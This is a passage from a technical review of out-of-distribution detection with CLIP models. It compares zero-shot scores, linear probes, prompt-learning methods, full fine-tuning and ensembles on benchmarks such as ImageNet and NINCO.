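With CLIP-B, the same trained layer is 17 points worse than MCM or 7 points better, depending on which score is used. The energy score gives the better result, but it closes only about two-fifths of the gap between MCM and NegLabel.

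Zero-shot CLIP gives similar values to all the class names, and MCM's softmax brings out the small differences. Training with the usual classification loss already pushes the correct class's output far above the others, so a further softmax gives many images, including OOD ones, a probability close to 1. Energy keeps the overall size of the outputs, which the softmax discards. With CLIP-L, the softmax score after training detected OOD images much less well than MCM, even though training raised accuracy from 73.28% to 84.12%.

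The gain from energy may be smaller than it appears in the table. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) reports results for its own probe, trained on CLIP-B. With energy, the probe's average FPR95 on the same four sets was about 44%, no better than MCM's published result. Compared with the paper's own run of MCM, the probe did much better on iNaturalist (24.36% against 52.15%) but worse on SUN (50.30% against 40.34%). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found little benefit with ViT-B/16, where their probe averaged 80.72% AUROC over near and far OOD on ImageNet-1k, against 80.12% for MCM.

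Larger models benefit more from a probe. With ViT-G/14, a CLIP model with 1.8 billion parameters, Adaloglou and colleagues measured an AUROC on NINCO of 83.4% for zero-shot MCM, 89.1% for a probe with the softmax score and 90.4% for a probe with the energy score. The choice of score matters much less here, so the poor softmax result on far OOD doesn't hold in general.

Most of that gain doesn't require human labels. In a method they call pseudo-label probing, Adaloglou and colleagues used CLIP to predict the class of each ID training image from the class names, then trained the linear layer on those predictions. This reached 88.7%, about three-quarters of the way from MCM's score to that of the probe trained on true labels. The number of images does matter, since a probe trained on only a few labelled images got 83.0% with the energy score, slightly worse than no training.

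### Training images with misleading backgrounds

Fine-tuning can also teach a detector to rely on the background. In the Waterbirds dataset, the type of bird correlates with the background, so water birds mostly appear over water. Ming and colleagues used it as the ID set and tested on OOD images with the same backgrounds but no birds, such as a boat on water. MCM had an FPR95 of 5.87%, while the maximum softmax of a fine-tuned CLIP had 39.57%. They attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which exposes the model to the correlation between bird and background, whereas zero-shot CLIP is not trained on this data.

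This explanation is plausible, but the softmax score may also be partly responsible, and the paper doesn't report energy results for the fine-tuned model that would help test this. Using ID images isn't harmful in itself. A third detector, which measures the distance from an image to each class's average image vector, also used the Waterbirds training images and had an FPR95 of only 2.21%. It isn't a general solution, though, because its AUROC on ImageNet-1k was just 73.14%.

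On the other small tests, fine-tuning changed OOD detection little. With ten ImageNet classes as the ID set and 20 related ones as OOD, the fine-tuned model had an FPR95 of 9.38% and MCM had 5.00%. With the sets swapped, the figures were 12.51% and 12.91%. On Food-101, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5% but left far-OOD AUROC almost unchanged (99.5% against 99.4%), because MCM already made almost no errors.

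### Tuning on a few images without OOD prompts

Few-shot methods typically use 1 to 16 images per class. Many rely on prompt learning, a technique from natural language processing that CoOp first applied to CLIP. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors and leaves the class name in place. Training keeps CLIP's two encoders fixed and adjusts only those vectors, so that each ID image matches its own class name better than the others.

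In their survey, Miyai and colleagues trace few-shot OOD detection to two papers from June 2023. In one of them, *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, Ming and Li combined MCM with prompt learning and with adapters, which are small trainable additions to a fixed model. Miyai and colleagues describe this combination as effective. It keeps MCM's score and changes only the vectors used to compute it.

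The other paper introduced LoCoOp, which also learns from the backgrounds of ID photos. A photo of a dog in a garden contains patches of grass and fence that don't show the dog. LoCoOp treats such patches as OOD examples and trains the prompts so that the patches don't match any ID name. This avoids collecting OOD images, although grass and fences are poor substitutes for OOD objects such as a wolf. GalLoP instead learns from the patches that do show the ID object. It trains a varied set of prompts on whole images and on patches to pick up finer details of each class.

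These methods change the training. Jung, Dipnall and colleagues (2024), in *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score*, change the score instead. They take prompts that someone has already trained and compute the text vector of the learned words alone, with no class name after them. If $m(x)$ is the image's highest similarity to an ID name and $c(x)$ its similarity to this nameless text, the contrastive logit score (CLS) is

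$$S_{\text{CLS}}(x) = m(x) - \beta\, c(x)$$

Suppose an unusual ID photo has $m=0.26$ and $c=0.18$, and a lookalike from outside the list has $m=0.27$ and $c=0.21$. The maximum similarity alone ranks the lookalike higher. With $\beta=1$, the ID photo scores 0.08 and the lookalike 0.06, so the ID photo correctly ranks higher.

The ID training images determine $\beta$:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_n (c_n-\bar{c})(m_n-\bar{m})}{\sum_n (c_n-\bar{c})^2}$$

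$\beta$ is the slope of the line that best predicts $m$ from $c$, so subtracting $\beta c$ leaves the part of the best match that is not explained by the nameless text. Jung and colleagues tested CLS with eight prompt-learning methods on 13 datasets, and it beat MaxLogit in 100 of the 104 cases. The average gain in AUROC ranged from 1.1 points for CoOp to 4.2 for LoCoOp.

CLS is a borderline case of a score that uses only the ID names, because Jung and colleagues treat the nameless text as a stand-in for an unknown class, much like the neutral prompts that Lee and colleagues added to MCM. MaxLogit and energy are clearer cases.

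### Learning OOD prompts from ID images

A few-shot method that adds OOD prompts has to learn what lies outside the ID classes using only training images of those classes.

LSN and NegPrompt both learn negative prompts. Miyai and colleagues report that both start from the observation that a phrase such as "not a photo of a dog" doesn't capture what makes an image OOD, which is similar to a finding in the CLIPN paper. LSN learns a separate set of negative prompts for each ID class, while NegPrompt learns several negative templates that all the classes share.

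The shared templates also work with class names for which the user has no images. The NegPrompt paper tested this by training on a small subset of the ID classes and then running the detector with the full list. This would help a user who keeps adding classes, although LoCoOp can also handle new names by placing them after its learned vectors.

ID-like prompts are designed to detect near-OOD images. The method cuts regions out of the ID training images, finds those that look somewhat like the ID class but don't really show it, and learns prompts to match them. These prompts should lie closer to the ID classes than LoCoOp's patches of grass or the distant dictionary words that NegMining selects.

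### Both families with the same images

Jung and colleagues ran methods from both families with 16 images per class and a ViT-B/16 encoder. For 11 datasets, they used half the classes as ID and the other half as near OOD. The other two tests used CIFAR-10 as ID with CIFAR-100 as OOD, and the reverse. PromptSRC is a prompt-learning method designed to generalise well to new classes. The table gives average AUROC over all 13 tests.

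| Detector | ID images per class | OOD prompts | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | None | 71.03% |
| NegLabel | 0 | Dictionary words | 78.50% |
| CLIPN | 0 | Negated names | 79.64% |
| LoCoOp, GL-MCM score | 16 | None | 80.87% |
| NegPrompt | 16 | Learned | 81.55% |
| PromptSRC, energy | 16 | None | 84.60% |
| PromptSRC, MaxLogit | 16 | None | 85.09% |
| PromptSRC, CLS | 16 | Nameless text | 87.07% |

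Neither family has a clear advantage in these comparisons once both have the same training images. Without training images, NegLabel leads MCM by 7.5 points. With 16 per class, NegPrompt leads LoCoOp by 0.7 points and trails PromptSRC with MaxLogit by 3.5. The 3.5-point gap is better evidence about PromptSRC than about OOD prompts, because in a separate comparison by Jung and colleagues, MaxLogit averaged 83.85% with PromptSRC and between 77.55% and 81.12% with the seven other training methods.

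The 14-point rise from MCM to PromptSRC with MaxLogit reflects a change of score as well as training. Most of these datasets take their class names from one narrow category, such as aircraft models or flowers, where MaxLogit can beat MCM without any training. On the aircraft dataset, MCM's AUROC was 28.07%, far worse than guessing.

How much the training images help depends heavily on the dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, MCM and NegLabel had AUROCs of 50.97% and 53.02%, and PromptSRC with MaxLogit reached 80.02%. CLIP matches class names to such images poorly, and a few examples seem to correct this. On ImageNet, NegLabel without training images did as well as PromptSRC with them (94.72% against 94.66%). That test may be easier than its "near" label suggests, because if the two halves of the classes follow ImageNet's usual order, the first is mostly animals and the second mostly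 objects.

In a newer comparison, *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) keep all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. They reran CoOp, LoCoOp and ID-like prompts with ViT-B/16, alongside their own few-shot method, MM-Log. The far-OOD column averages FPR95 over the four usual sets.

| Method | OOD prompts | Far OOD | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | None | 44.24% | 78.00% |
| LoCoOp | None | 38.85% | 72.04% |
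| ID-like | Learned | 36.36% | 78.93% |
| MM-Log | None | 18.53% | 59.38% |

ID-like prompts do slightly better than LoCoOp on far OOD, but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. On NINCO they do seven points worse, although the method was designed for images close to the ID classes. One explanation is that a crop of an ID photo, such as a dog's back, doesn't differ from the ID classes in the same way as a real lookalike, such as a wolf.

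Results for these methods vary a lot between papers. Yang and colleagues list average far-OOD figures of 28.66% for LoCoOp, 30.22% for LSN and 30.07% for ID-like prompts. Their LoCoOp figure is ten points better than the one from the rerun by Tamang and colleagues. In both lists, though, LoCoOp and ID-like prompts are close to each other on far OOD and do worse than zero-shot NegLabel (25.40%).

MM-Log shows that ID images can take a detector past NegLabel without any OOD prompts. It keeps the original image and text vectors, $z_0$ and $t_0$, next to versions adapted to the ID images, $z_a$ and $t_a$. For each class it adds up all four similarities between them:

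$$S = z_0\cdot t_0 + z_0\cdot t_a + z_a\cdot t_0 + z_a\cdot t_a$$

The detection score is the energy of these sums over the classes. The idea is that an OOD image may match the adapted vectors through some accidental cue, but must also match the original ones to pass as a known class.

The improvement depends on the mixed terms. On the far-OOD sets, the original vectors alone gave an FPR95 of 42.63%, the adapted ones alone 45.88%, and the two similarities added together 46.61%. Including the mixed terms lowered it to 18.53%. The 42.63% figure probably comes from MCM's score rather than energy, because Yang and colleagues list 82.21% for energy with zero-shot CLIP. Even so, using only the adapted vectors brought no gain.

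Tamang and colleagues also prove that the sum for a class has an upper limit, which falls as the adapted vectors turn away from the original ones. The limit starts at 4, but a good match in CLIP typically has a similarity of around 0.3, and four of those add up to only 1.2. The limit wouldn't drop to 1.2 until a vector had turned by about 145 degrees. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the improvement unless training raises the similarities a great deal.

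MM-Log's far-OOD result is also lower than the roughly 27% that a flawless detector would get on those contaminated sets. Its FPR95 of 59.38% on the cleaner NINCO is stronger evidence, compared with about 68% for NegLabel in the *NegRefine* tests.

These comparisons leave out the obvious combination of NegLabel's dictionary words with ID images, though two methods come close to it. Selecting words with ID images, as InterNeg does, lowered NegLabel's far-OOD error by only about a point. LAPT, which finds or generates its own training images from the ID names and learns prompts for both ID and OOD classes, also made a small gain on far OOD, reaching 23.40%. On NINCO and SSB-hard, however, Yang and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 58.94% for LAPT and 69.45% for NegLabel. Images may therefore help methods with added labels mainly on near OOD, where the dictionary is weakest.

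### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning trains the image encoder itself, usually on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Adaloglou and colleagues compared publicly available, fully fine-tuned CLIP models with their own linear probes. They scored the fine-tuned models with the maximum softmax and the probes with energy. The table gives FPR95, and the far-OOD columns are averages over the four usual sets.

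| Model | Far OOD, full tuning | Far OOD, probe | NINCO, full tuning | NINCO, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | 53.8% | 44.0% | 63.7% | 78.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 46.8% | 34.3% | 56.8% | 67.1% |
| CLIP ViT-H | 44.3% | 26.1% | 55.5% | 55.4% |

Adaloglou and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is often unnecessary. The far-OOD results support this, but on NINCO the fully tuned ViT-B and ViT-L accept far fewer OOD images. The AUROC results are mixed, with full tuning ahead for ViT-B (80.94% against 79.23%) and the probe ahead for ViT-L (86.32% against 84.27%).

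Part of the far-OOD difference probably comes from the scoring methods, since the maximum softmax did so badly on far-OOD data after linear probing. Adaloglou and colleagues' test of three other image models, trained on ImageNet-21K, avoids this problem because it used the energy score throughout. On NINCO, linear probes on the original models had AUROCs of 95.2% to 95.9%, and the versions fully tuned on ImageNet-1k were 3 to 7 points lower. Full tuning can therefore damage detection even when the scoring method stays the same.

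Tu and colleagues examined 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Fine-tuning generally made the models more accurate classifiers, but some detected OOD images worse than their zero-shot versions did. The comparison again combines the effect of training with the effect of changing the score from MCM to the trained classifier's maximum softmax probability.

Fine-tuning also changed which features the models rely on. Tu and colleagues tested models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and measured the share of correct answers that matched the shape rather than the texture. For ViT-B/16, this share fell from 47% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 47% with CoOp, which doesn't change the image encoder. They don't show that this change causes the weaker detection.

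Models fine-tuned first on ImageNet-12K, a larger set of ImageNet classes, and then on ImageNet-1k detected OOD images better than the other fine-tuned models on every test, including NINCO, though they were not much more accurate. Tu and colleagues suggest that the broader set bridges the gap between CLIP's original training data and ImageNet-1k, which helps the model keep its general knowledge.

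A simpler explanation is that ImageNet-12K contains labelled images of thousands of classes outside ImageNet-1k. A model that has learned to tell wolves from dogs should be better at detecting that a wolf isn't one of the listed dogs. The high NINCO results for the models trained on ImageNet-21K fit this explanation. If it is right, the extra training images serve roughly the same purpose as added text labels, so these models aren't a fair example of what ID images alone can achieve.

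### Combining trained and zero-shot classifiers

COOkeD, an ensemble by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, averages the class probabilities from three models: zero-shot CLIP, a linear probe on CLIP's image vectors, and an ordinary image classifier trained on the ID images. The detection score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. COOkeD uses no OOD prompts.

The table gives COOkeD's AUROC with a ResNet-50 as the ordinary classifier and a ViT-B/16 CLIP model. The last two columns show its lead, in points, over zero-shot NegLabel with the same CLIP model.

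| ID dataset | Near OOD | Far OOD | Lead, near | Lead, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 76.28% | 93.48% | 3.1 | −1.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | 89.09% | 97.72% | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.89% | 90.59% | 16.8 | 23.8 |
| Satellite images | 92.54% | 99.28% | 26.7 | 0.8 |
| Textures | 79.40% | 97.86% | 24.4 | 7.2 |

On ImageNet, using the training images adds about three points on near OOD, while NegLabel stays slightly ahead on far OOD. On the other datasets, the images help far more than NegLabel's words, especially on near OOD. On textures, the linear probe alone averages 88.71%, slightly better than the full ensemble's 88.63%.

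The ensemble is more useful on ImageNet-1k, where it averages 84.88%, compared with 80.72% for the probe alone. But a user with the full ImageNet training set may not need CLIP, since SCALE, a post-hoc method, averages 88.94% on the same test with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.

COOkeD needs one full classifier and one linear layer for each new list of classes, and it runs two image models on every test image. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it a poor fit for devices with little computing power.

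### How much of the gap closes

On the usual far-OOD tests for ImageNet-1k, LoCoOp closes about a quarter of the gap between MCM and NegLabel in the rerun by Tamang and colleagues, and about four-fifths in the figures that Yang and colleagues list. MM-Log closes the whole gap, though nobody else seems to have reproduced that result yet.

On near OOD and unusual subjects, fine-tuning on ID images generally improves detection more than adding NegLabel's words. When methods with and without learned OOD prompts train on the same few images, the OOD prompts bring no consistent benefit. These prompts are derived from ID photos, so good outside names might still help.

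Fine-tuning uses anywhere from 16 images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet-1k, to the whole training set. A new list of classes usually requires new images and new training, whereas MCM and NegLabel need only the new names.

Trained detectors can also lose some of CLIP's generality. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues added corrupted, stylised and unusually difficult pictures of ImageNet classes to the ID test images. A good detector should still accept these pictures. The average AUROC of the ViT-B/16 probe fell from 80.72% to 62.12%, while that of an ensemble of three zero-shot CLIP models fell only from 83.26% to 74.76%. The ensemble includes a larger model, which may explain part of the difference, but a probe on that larger model also fell by 15 points.

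Few-shot tuning can also make detection worse than it is with zero-shot MCM. With ten ImageNet classes as the ID set and 20 related ones as OOD, Tamang and colleagues list an FPR95 of 28.20% for LoCoOp, while zero-shot MCM had 5.00% in its original test. MM-Log had 0.87%, so tuning doesn't always have this effect. A user with a short list of everyday classes should check that a tuned detector beats MCM before relying on it.
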